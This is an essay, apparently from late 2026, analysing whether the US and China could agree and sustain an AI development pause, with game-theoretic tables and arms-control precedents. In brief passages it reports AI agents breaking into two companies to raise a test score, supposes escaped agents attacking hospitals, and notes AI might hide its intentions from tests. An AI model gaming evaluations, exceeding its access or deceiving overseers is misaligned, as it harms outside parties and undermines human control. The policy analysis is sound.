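The Trump administration began with an executive order in January 2025 that told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, described a race "to achieve global dominance". A government with that goal would find it hard to accept any pause that let China catch up.

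Trump still opposed new limits on AI when Xi arrived. He expected they would discuss "super intelligence", his new name for AI, but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and said China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). He was only partly right about China, because Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

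As with Amodei, only some of Trump's stated objections depend on China. He has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks restrictions would give China an edge, and a pause that China verifiably observed would remove that concern. But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day he met Xi again in Shenzhen, he said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. He would still have that objection if China signed.

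His position shifted slightly that autumn. Eight weeks after saying he wanted no change, he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance reported. He acknowledged that they had not discussed what the minimum was.

### What the September summit committed them to

The main result of the September summit was a way to report accidents. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it also left untested what each side would give up over chips.

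The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet contained two commitments on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents.

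China's official account, in Wang (2026), *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, lists the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The summit committed the two governments to talk and to set up a way to send warnings. It set no limit on training, gave inspectors no access to data centres and created no penalty for failing to report an accident. Either government could abandon the arrangement without breaking a treaty.

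The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick warning could help persuade Beijing that the US government had not ordered the attack. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach at Hugging Face. The channel would therefore depend on companies detecting accidents quickly and reporting them.

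EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that, nearly two months after the summit, the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Leaving the alert threshold vague may have helped them agree, but it makes it easy for either side to decide that an embarrassing accident falls below it.

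In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow development.

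After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This sounds broader than the understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could observe it without slowing their development of more capable systems. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

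These steps resemble the start of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues described, in which secure channels and information exchanges come before limits on training. But governments that never intend to accept limits could take the same steps, because a hotline also makes a race less dangerous. A better sign of progress towards a pause would be for each government to tell the other about large training runs in advance, which would require both to give up some secrecy.

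### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A few days after Xi left, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Leaders from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company attended the White House meeting.

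The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and outside audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If the companies carry out the audits properly, outsiders could learn much more about how they control their strongest models. None of the reported terms limits how capable those models may become or how quickly companies may improve them.

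*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) makes clear that the Accord also creates no legally binding rules. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but it could probably withdraw from the Accord without penalty. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

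Before agreeing to stop its own AI companies, Beijing would want to know that Washington could stop American ones. A voluntary accord gives no such assurance. A law that let American officials inspect frontier developers and halt a dangerous training run would make an American promise more believable, even if Congress had passed it for domestic reasons.

Trump evidently did not aim to slow the industry down, since he also backed building more data centres at the time, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

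### Who would stay ahead?

If the two governments decided to slow AI down, they would have to choose what to limit, and almost any choice would favour one of them.

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, their average lag from 2023 to 2025. If both countries stop training stronger models at the same time, China remains behind for as long as the pause lasts. If they instead cap models at the level of today's best, Chinese companies can keep working until they reach it, and America loses its lead. If both countries halve their rate of progress, China takes 14 months to reach America's present level instead of seven.

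China would presumably prefer the ceiling, and the United States one of the other two. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. At the September summit, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said a fair relationship meant "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages". He was talking about relations in general, but a pause that locked in America's lead would be a clear example of what he was rejecting.

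China has faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. It denounced the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and tested its own bomb the following year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. More recently it has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting warheads, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

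A deal could nevertheless benefit both sides, because a pause lowers the chance that both lose everything. To see how much room this leaves for bargaining, let s be China's share of the benefits and influence that AI eventually brings under a deal. Let u be the American government's estimate of its own chance of winning a race, and c the Chinese government's estimate of its own. As before, B is the risk of catastrophe without a pause and P is the risk with a durable one. For simplicity, suppose that the loser of the race gets nothing, and that everyone gets nothing after a catastrophe.

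China gains from the deal if s(1 − P) > c(1 − B), and the United States gains if (1 − s)(1 − P) > u(1 − B). Both conditions hold when

c(1 − B)/(1 − P) < s < 1 − u(1 − B)/(1 − P).

The table sets P at 5% and varies the rest.

| Situation | B | u | c | Least China would accept | Most the US would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the US to win | 25% | 80% | 20% | 16% | 37% |
| China is more hopeful | 25% | 80% | 50% | 39% | 37% |
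| The US restricts China's progress | 25% | 90% | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| Both think AI is safer | 10% | 80% | 20% | 19% | 24% |

In the first row, any share between 16% and 37% leaves both countries better off. In the second, no deal is possible, although both governments still accept that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe. The Americans think they have an 80% chance of winning and the Chinese think they have a 50% chance, which adds up to 130% even though only one side can win.

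The range of acceptable shares depends heavily on the perceived danger. In the last row, lowering the risk without a pause from 25% to 10% shrinks that range from 21 percentage points to five. Two governments that saw no difference in risk between racing and pausing would have nothing to gain from a deal.

A pause that gave China only a 10% share would fail in every row. China would accept that share only if it put its chance of winning a race below about 13%. Washington can therefore make a deal more attractive to China either by offering better terms or by worsening China's prospects without a deal.

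### Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttling

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October, that China would never accept a pacing agreement that left it permanently in second place. They therefore recommend that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal, in effect trading throttling for pacing.

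Washington would most obviously restrict China's supply of advanced chips and its access to rented computing power abroad, though it could restrict other trade too. The third row of the table shows how this might work. Restrictions lower China's estimate of its own chances from 50% to 30%, so it becomes willing to accept a smaller share. But they also raise America's confidence from 80% to 90%, so it concedes less. A deal becomes possible, but only within a narrow range.

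A threat of this kind works only with a believable promise to stop if the other side agrees. If Chinese leaders expect Washington to keep restricting them whatever they sign, they gain nothing by signing. They have some reason to expect that, because many American supporters of chip controls want to hold back China's military as well as make AI safer. Washington would have to say in advance which restrictions it would lift and what China would have to do in return.

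It would also have to accept that China, once it had the chips, could use them to close part of the gap, unless the agreement also limited what China could train. If the final agreement still kept China permanently second, the problem the threat was meant to solve would remain.

China can make threats too, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them, shortly after Washington extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned companies. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

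That episode partly supports Goldstein and Salib's case by showing that the two countries can trade one restriction for another. But it also shows that a threat may only cancel out an opposing threat. An American president who wanted China to slow its AI development might end up using that leverage to restore rare earth supplies instead. The rare earths dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen summit.

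### Wenger's cap on data centres

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger suggested a deal with less emphasis on threats. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before Xi's September visit, he proposed that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. He thinks recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding large amounts of computing capacity, and that even a rough limit would therefore delay it considerably.

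Wenger bases the proposal on nuclear non-proliferation. Countries would declare their largest data centres, as they declare nuclear sites. Inspectors would visit the data centres and keep accounts of processors and memory chips. He thinks data centres that use a gigawatt or more would be easier to find than uranium enrichment plants.

Wenger argues that a slowdown would benefit both countries in ways besides avoiding danger. China would have time to build domestic demand and rely less on exports, and America would have time to fix its energy supply. AI companies would also benefit, he says, because their customers are years away from making full use of existing models. Each company has to keep spending because its rivals do, but if they all slowed, revenue could catch up with investment. Wenger expects share prices to fall, but he prefers a managed fall now to a worse one after companies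 have borrowed more.

If he is right, bargaining is much less of a problem, because a slowdown increases the total gains the countries can share. But the gains he describes are uneven. A company that expects to dominate the industry in three years may prefer to keep spending, and China can try to raise domestic demand without slowing AI.

Negotiators setting a limit in gigawatts would also have to settle who stays ahead. Suppose America has 40 gigawatts of AI data centres and China has 10. America's advantage would fall from four to one to three to one if each could add five gigawatts, but would stay the same if each could add 25%. American negotiators would therefore want percentages and Chinese negotiators would want equal amounts. China might also complain that its own chips generally do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so it would get less computing from each gigawatt unless it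 could buy American chips.

The cap would slow some kinds of progress more than others. If computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, a country that keeps replacing its chips could do about four times as much computing after three years without building new facilities. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs only about 42 megawatts, so the cap would not prevent one. It would do more to limit how many AI researchers a company could run at once and how many experiments they could try, which is the part of recursive self-improvement that Wenger worries about.

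The non-proliferation analogy has another weakness. Most countries agreed to stay permanently behind the nuclear powers in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Many also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. None of that describes China's position in AI. Wenger's offer to let other countries build additional data centres for their own populations is closer to the original bargain, and could make the plan more attractive to India or Brazil than to China.

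Wenger compared the opportunity to Richard Nixon's visit to China and expected a deal to be popular, because Americans on the left and right both oppose new data centres. Trump did not take the opportunity. He agreed to a hotline at the September summit, and within days he was promoting more data-centre construction.

### Export controls as leverage or an obstacle

People who want China to slow down disagree about what to do with export controls. Goldstein and Salib would trade them, or something like them, for an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He sees the controls as a way to keep the lead that lets American companies slow down. A country cannot do both with the same restriction, because trading it away means lifting it.

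Amodei's approach does not need China's consent, because America would still be ahead if negotiations failed. But it gives China little reason to agree to anything it did not already want, so it suits hotlines and bans on AI-designed biological weapons better than a pause. Goldstein and Salib's approach could achieve more, but it risks giving up part of America's lead for promises that China may not keep.

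Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a different objection in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He accepted that Amodei's case for controls might be sound but thought putting them first, and calling China a grave danger, left little political room for a deal. He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. Falcucci would start with what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did over nuclear weapons.

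Harsh language and chip controls did not prevent the agreements of 2026. China accepted the incident channel less than two weeks after its commerce ministry denounced Amodei's essay. On 16 November the United States announced tighter restrictions on advanced chips, and three days later Trump and Xi met and spoke of guardrails. But China gave up almost nothing in these agreements. It might set up a hotline despite chip controls but refuse to let American inspectors into its data centres until Washington lifted those controls.

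The chip controls are also unproven as leverage, because Washington has not publicly offered to relax them in return for slower AI development. It left them out of the September proposal. AI was one of many subjects in Shenzhen, where the two governments were also discussing oil shipments, rare earths and tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods, and Trump wanted Xi to buy more from American farmers. If Trump relaxed the controls to sell more soybeans, he could not use the same concession to obtain a pause.

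In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group compares two American policies toward China, a transactional approach and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path could be the worst preparation for a pause. Loosely enforced controls do little to slow China, and if Washington occasionally relaxes them for unrelated reasons, China may wait for the next relaxation instead of making concessions.

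How much China would concede to have the controls lifted is also uncertain. In 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weakened chip, the H20, and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. The regulators may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or to hold out for something better. Chinese companies have been much more eager to get Nvidia's best chips and have acquired some through smugglers. Their recent delays also suggest that losing rented computing power hurts them.

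Offering China rented computing power may be better than selling it chips. Once America has sold China a million chips, it cannot easily take them back if China breaks the agreement. If Chinese companies instead rent the same chips in data centres outside China, the owners can cut them off within hours and inspectors can monitor their use of the chips. Washington could expand that access every few months for as long as China kept to the deal. But the ease of cutting off access would also make the offer less attractive to Beijing, which has spent years trying to depend less on technology that Washington can switch off.

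## Would a pause last, and what would a broken one cost?

If the United States and China ever agreed to a pause, it would have a fair chance of lasting a year or two. It probably would not last several decades, because most of the pressures against it grow with time. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, while MIRI's draft treaty could stay in force for decades. Amodei and MIRI could therefore agree on how long a pause would probably last and still disagree about whether one is feasible.

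Amodei doubts that countries would sign a pause agreement, and doubts even more that they would keep one. Accounts of his December post differ on what could provide extra time. Reuters reported that a global pause could. EconoTimes reported that, in an optimistic scenario, the time would come from export controls and regulations, which he thinks are more realistic. If EconoTimes is right, Amodei hopes to get the benefit of a short pause without relying on China to keep an agreement.

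Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. It then has an 81% chance of lasting two years, a 35% chance of lasting ten and a 12% chance of lasting the 20 years that the campaign group ControlAI has proposed. The figures for the longer pauses may be too high, since the yearly chance of collapse would probably rise.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A pause might not last because training gets cheaper. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) noted that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive to produce, a decade of further progress could bring the cost back to where it started. Training methods improve even faster. Barnett thought human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million at the time he wrote. The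 number of companies able to break a pause could therefore grow from a handful to thousands while it was in force.

Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Under most proposals, companies would keep their data centres and go on serving customers, so a government that wanted to leave the pause could reassign the chips to training within days, without building anything. It would have little reason to honour the exit terms in MIRI's draft.

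A change of government could also end a pause. In 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed with Iran on limits to its nuclear programme. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Senate ratification gives an agreement more standing but does not make it permanent. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, even though the Senate had ratified it. Chinese negotiators would know that a pause signed in 2027 might have to survive a new American president in January 2029.

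China has no competitive elections, but a pause there could weaken even if national policy stayed the same. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of ControlAI's proposal, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. A provincial government that wanted a successful AI company might not check closely what the company was training.

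Finally, cheating becomes more rewarding the longer a pause lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over China at no more than a year. With leads that small, a secret project could change who is ahead within a year. It could also use every improvement in chips and training methods made since the pause began, so a project that cheats in the third year can advance further than one that cheats in the first.

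Progress on safety during a pause could make the pause less stable. Katzke and Futerman argue for cooperation partly because the winner of a race might lose control of its AI, but safety researchers would spend the pause trying to solve that problem. With the payoffs used earlier for the United States and China, racing alone becomes better than a mutual pause once the winner has more than a two-thirds chance of keeping control. If two years of good research raised that chance from 50% to 70%, each government would have a new reason to cheat.

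*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under specific conditions. Self-interest is a sounder basis for an agreement than goodwill, but those conditions have to hold for the whole moratorium. Both sides may keep a pause out of fear at first and later need inspectors to maintain it.

### How an overhang builds up

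One worry raised in the 2023 debate was compute overhang, in which chips accumulate during a pause. New ideas can accumulate too.

Suppose the leading companies stop training stronger models for two years and nothing else changes. Chipmakers keep selling, because people still use the existing models, and each company's computing power doubles every year. Researchers keep testing ideas on small models and make training three times as efficient each year, the rate that MIRI's draft assumes. After the two years, a company has four times as much computing power and can train nine times as efficiently, so its next training run can be, in effect, 36 times as large as its last.

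Without the pause, the company would have released six models, assuming a markedly better one every four months, and people could have found faults in each before the next arrived. After the pause, it might go straight to the sixth. It would get there no sooner than without the pause, so the added danger comes from the size of the jump.

The jump is smaller if the pause also covers chips and research:

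| What continues during the two years | Growth in effective compute | Normal progress made in one jump |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production, and research at full speed | 36-fold | 24 months |
| Research at full speed, but no additional chips | 9-fold | 15 months |
| Slower research (1.5-fold a year), no additional chips | 2.25-fold | 5 months |

This is the best reply to the overhang argument, and MIRI's draft would restrict all three. But the extra restrictions make a pause much harder to agree on. Nora Belrose pointed out in 2023 that graphics chips have many uses in consumer electronics and science, so stopping their improvement is politically harder than stopping a few training runs. Halting production would also devastate Nvidia, and its shareholders and suppliers would lobby against the halt for as long as it lasted.

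Over a longer pause, hardware progress alone would become a serious problem. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. Belrose calculated that at this rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Existing models would improve without any new training, because cheaper computing would let them try more ideas and check their output.

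Companies could slow the accumulation of ideas by moving their researchers to other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If the whole industry did this, it would have fewer new training methods ready to use when the pause ended and more safety techniques.

Governments could also lift the pause gradually. To spread a 36-fold increase over a year, they could let the largest permitted training run double about every ten weeks. Belrose doubted that they would manage this, because countries outside the agreement would be catching up, and the closer they came, the stronger the pressure would be to lift every restriction at once.

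### Karnofsky's partial pause

Some people who would like a complete pause hesitate to campaign for one because they expect the campaign to produce something worse. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took this position in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world between 10% and 90%, and wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately.

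His ideal pause would cover general improvements in AI, the production of chips for large training runs, and research on better algorithms. It would end once people knew how to advance a little further at negligible risk, and another pause would start before the next dangerous step. He thought it plausible that this sequence should take decades.

He expected campaigners to get a partial pause. Some countries might join while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave companies free to improve algorithms, chips and the later stages of training. Weak enforcement might make the pause effectively voluntary, so that the people most worried about the risk stopped while the least worried carried on. When such a pause ended, progress could be far faster than it would otherwise have been, and the international race more intense. The public might also decide that the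 campaigners had raised a false alarm.

Bostrom has suggested that a pause could also go wrong if governments exempted national security work. Development would then move from companies to armed forces, with less outside scrutiny and more emphasis on destructive uses.

Karnofsky thought an American law against training models beyond the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first, no other country had joined and chip production continued. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to reverse it. He held both opinions with little confidence.

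Both pauses would allow an overhang to build up, so the overhang cannot explain the difference between them. Karnofsky hoped the law would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat, and that enforcement would improve later. A pause with gaps can improve if the public keeps supporting it, but an executive order may end before anyone has time to close them.

Other critics set a much higher standard. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the research group Internet Governance Project, argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. That is too strict for a short pause, because a firm with a few hundred chips could hardly get past today's frontier in two years. It is more reasonable for a pause of ten or twenty years, because by then such a firm might be able to do so with the chips it already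 had.

### Would a broken pause be worse than none?

Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire also relies on the claim that alignment researchers make progress by trying something on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. Belrose thinks that much of the theory they wrote in those years has aged badly, and that a pause would bring back similar conditions.

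This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023. If a pause began today, researchers could study today's models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Alignment has also not kept up with capability as well as Belrose hoped. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as anyone could expect, but three years later OpenAI's agents broke into two companies to get a better score on a test.

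But the same incident supports Belrose on another point. Nobody could have learned from studying GPT-4 how a large group of capable agents behaves. A long pause might leave researchers equally unprepared for problems that appear only in stronger models. They would probably learn the most in the first year or two.

Whether a broken pause is worse than none depends on how much researchers learn before it breaks. Suppose the risk is 25% without a pause, and the jump after a broken pause would raise it to 30%. If research during the pause removes a quarter of that 30%, the risk falls to 22.5%, and the pause was worth having even though it collapsed. If research removes only a tenth, the risk is 27%, which is worse than with no pause. In the earlier model, this kind of damage from a failed attempt raised the threshold for campaigning, but no one has measured how large it would be.

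How a pause ends also matters. If the parties abandon it together, they all restart from roughly the same position, with whatever safety methods they have found. If one has been cheating for a year, the honest parties discover that they are behind and have a strong reason to hurry. Inspections therefore help even if they cannot save the agreement, because they shorten the time between the first violation and its discovery.

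### A pause that nobody can end

Barnett had the opposite worry, that a pause might last far too long. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary halt, as Germany did when a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it. New nuclear plants, for example, are legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has been nearly flat since 1990.

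Officials would find it easier to extend a pause than to end it, because no developer can prove that a new model is safe. If the fear is that AI will hide its intentions, passing a test is weak evidence of safety. The longer the pause lasted, the more reluctant officials would be to end it, because they could foresee the overhang causing a sudden jump in capabilities. People who had never worried about extinction might also want to keep the ban to protect their jobs.

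Countries would be strongly tempted to break such a pause. Barnett compared the problem to tax havens. Governments generally agree that they would collect more revenue if every country taxed capital properly, but havens persist because each gains so much by undercutting the rest. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. Once anyone could train a dangerous model cheaply, he argued, only a global police state could enforce the ban, and the police state's effects on institutions and culture might outlast the ban. Belrose agreed, and would therefore oppose a global pause even if it were achievable.

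One reader replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that the danger is not fanciful, since about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. The reader has the better argument about democracies, which would probably let a pause lapse before they put cameras in every home. But campaigners who use that argument to answer the charge that they risk tyranny have to concede that an indefinite pause may not last.

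A short pause needs much more limited powers than a long one. During a two-year pause, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and the companies that own them, and would have little reason to examine home computers. Over several decades, they would have to watch ever smaller clusters and more researchers, although MIRI's draft would restrict some research from the beginning. The longer a pause lasts, the more its supporters have to choose between letting people evade it and watching people more closely.

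Advocates have proposed several safeguards in addition to inspections that report only a pass or a fail and the exceptions and withdrawal rights in MIRI's draft. Under Karnofsky's sequence of short advances, officials would need to judge only the next step, rather than declare AI safe once and for all. An expiry date would do more to prevent an indefinite ban, since a government that wanted to extend the pause would have to argue for it again. But every company would also know when to have its chips ready.

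### Battleships, 1922–36

Arms control offers some evidence about how long governments keep promises not to build things. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many of those they had. The treaty fixed the size of their battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. In 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States extended the halt to the end of 1936.

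The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, so governments exchanged information about their ships and relied on naval attachés and spies to catch cheating. Battleships were also hard to hide. Some governments still cheated on the weight of individual ships, and for several years they all competed to build cruisers, whose numbers the treaty had not limited. Companies under a pause on pretraining might similarly shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

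The limits on battleships held for nearly 15 years, until Japan left. Many of its naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and they gained influence as the government became more militaristic. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. In November 1937 it began building the Yamato, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Japan accepted the lower ratio only for a while, which supports Goldstein and Salib's warning that China will not accept permanent second place.

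A battleship took several years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond. A company can train a new model in months and copy it at almost no cost. An AI agreement with the same notice period would give little protection if the departing country could prepare in secret.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium resembles an AI pause more closely, because it stopped development without reducing existing arsenals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They stopped without signing a treaty or agreeing on inspections, and each relied on its own seismographs and air samples to detect tests. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

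At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. It had evidently prepared while the talks continued. Within about two months it had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion ever set off. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

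This is the best historical example of an overhang. Weapons designers had kept working for nearly three years and had many ideas to test. Barnett correctly lists the moratorium among those that governments later made permanent, but he leaves out its collapse. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the three countries banned all tests except those underground. They could check that narrower ban from outside one another's territory, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since.

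The breakdown therefore did not make a later agreement impossible, though it took a crisis to produce one. With AI there might be no second attempt, because a burst of development after a broken pause might produce a system that nobody can control. The 1962 tests spread radioactive fallout but left governments able to negotiate. Unlike a nuclear test, AI training also produces no seismic signal that another country could detect.

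### Biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but they learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President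 Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Tens of thousands of people had worked on the Soviet programme. If each had been even slightly likely to expose it, as in the earlier calculation about whistleblowers, it could not have stayed secret for so long. But Soviet scientists could not easily travel or speak to foreigners, and many worked on only one part of a project. An AI pause that relied on Chinese engineers to report violations could face the same problem.

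Large AI projects are easier to find than biological weapons programmes, because they need thousands of specialised chips, while a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in an ordinary building. Research on cheaper training methods is a closer parallel, since it also needs little equipment and has innocent uses. The Americans also had less to lose. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and little military use for germs. No government or company currently thinks it has so little to lose by giving up frontier AI.

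### Nuclear weapons since 1968

The most durable of the four agreements is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its members made it permanent in 1995. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

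Unlike the other three agreements, this one has international inspectors, but Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme while a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency discovered how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules, and countries that accepted them gave inspectors access to more sites and information. An agreement can therefore survive serious cheating, and its checks can improve afterwards, provided the cheat does not succeed first.

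The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stops countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. It did not stop the countries that already had them from building more, and the world's stockpile rose from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. A global AI pause would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, so the treaty is a better precedent for keeping other countries out of the race after the United States and China have agreed to stop.

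It also offers some experience of inspections in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the agency inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside two national bodies within Party-led ministries, and suggests that AI inspectors could work similarly. The arrangement shows that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors for decades. But as a recognised nuclear power, China chooses which civilian facilities to open to them and keeps its weapons sites closed. An AI pause would require inspectors to visit the data centres that China would least like them to see.

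## Is feasibility the main disagreement, or does it stand in for others?

People do disagree about whether a pause is feasible, but that disagreement often stands in for others, mainly about how hard alignment is and what a pause would achieve. If feasibility were the only disagreement, people who build advanced AI would say they were willing to stop if everyone else verifiably did, and they would work to make that possible. Several have said they would stop on that condition, but their work towards an agreement is harder to judge.

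### Would they stop if everyone did?

The question identifies people who would oppose a pause even if everyone complied with it. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, and only mistrust or the temptation to cheat prevents the pause. In what game theorists call deadlock, a player prefers the mutual race, as the United States would if it valued a mutual race at 5 and a mutual pause at 4. Inspections can't persuade such a player to pause, because it would rather race than have both sides pause.

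Judging by their public statements, Hassabis and Anthropic are not in deadlock, while Huang probably is. Altman and Musk are harder to place because they have endorsed a slower pace, which doesn't show whether they would accept a halt.

It is easy to say yes to a hypothetical question about a global pause, because the less likely a pause is, the less likely people are to have to act on their answer.

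People also respond to a different question from the one they were asked. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter proposes that the US and China both pause, and the opponent keeps replying that China will win if America stops alone. An AI builder who gives that answer hasn't addressed a pause that China also observes.

### What Amodei means by "undesirable"

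Amodei's last two statements seem to conflict. On 30 November he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, but on 6 December he said the world should try for one. One of his objections is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that China verifiably observed would largely remove it. His other two objections, AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, would remain.

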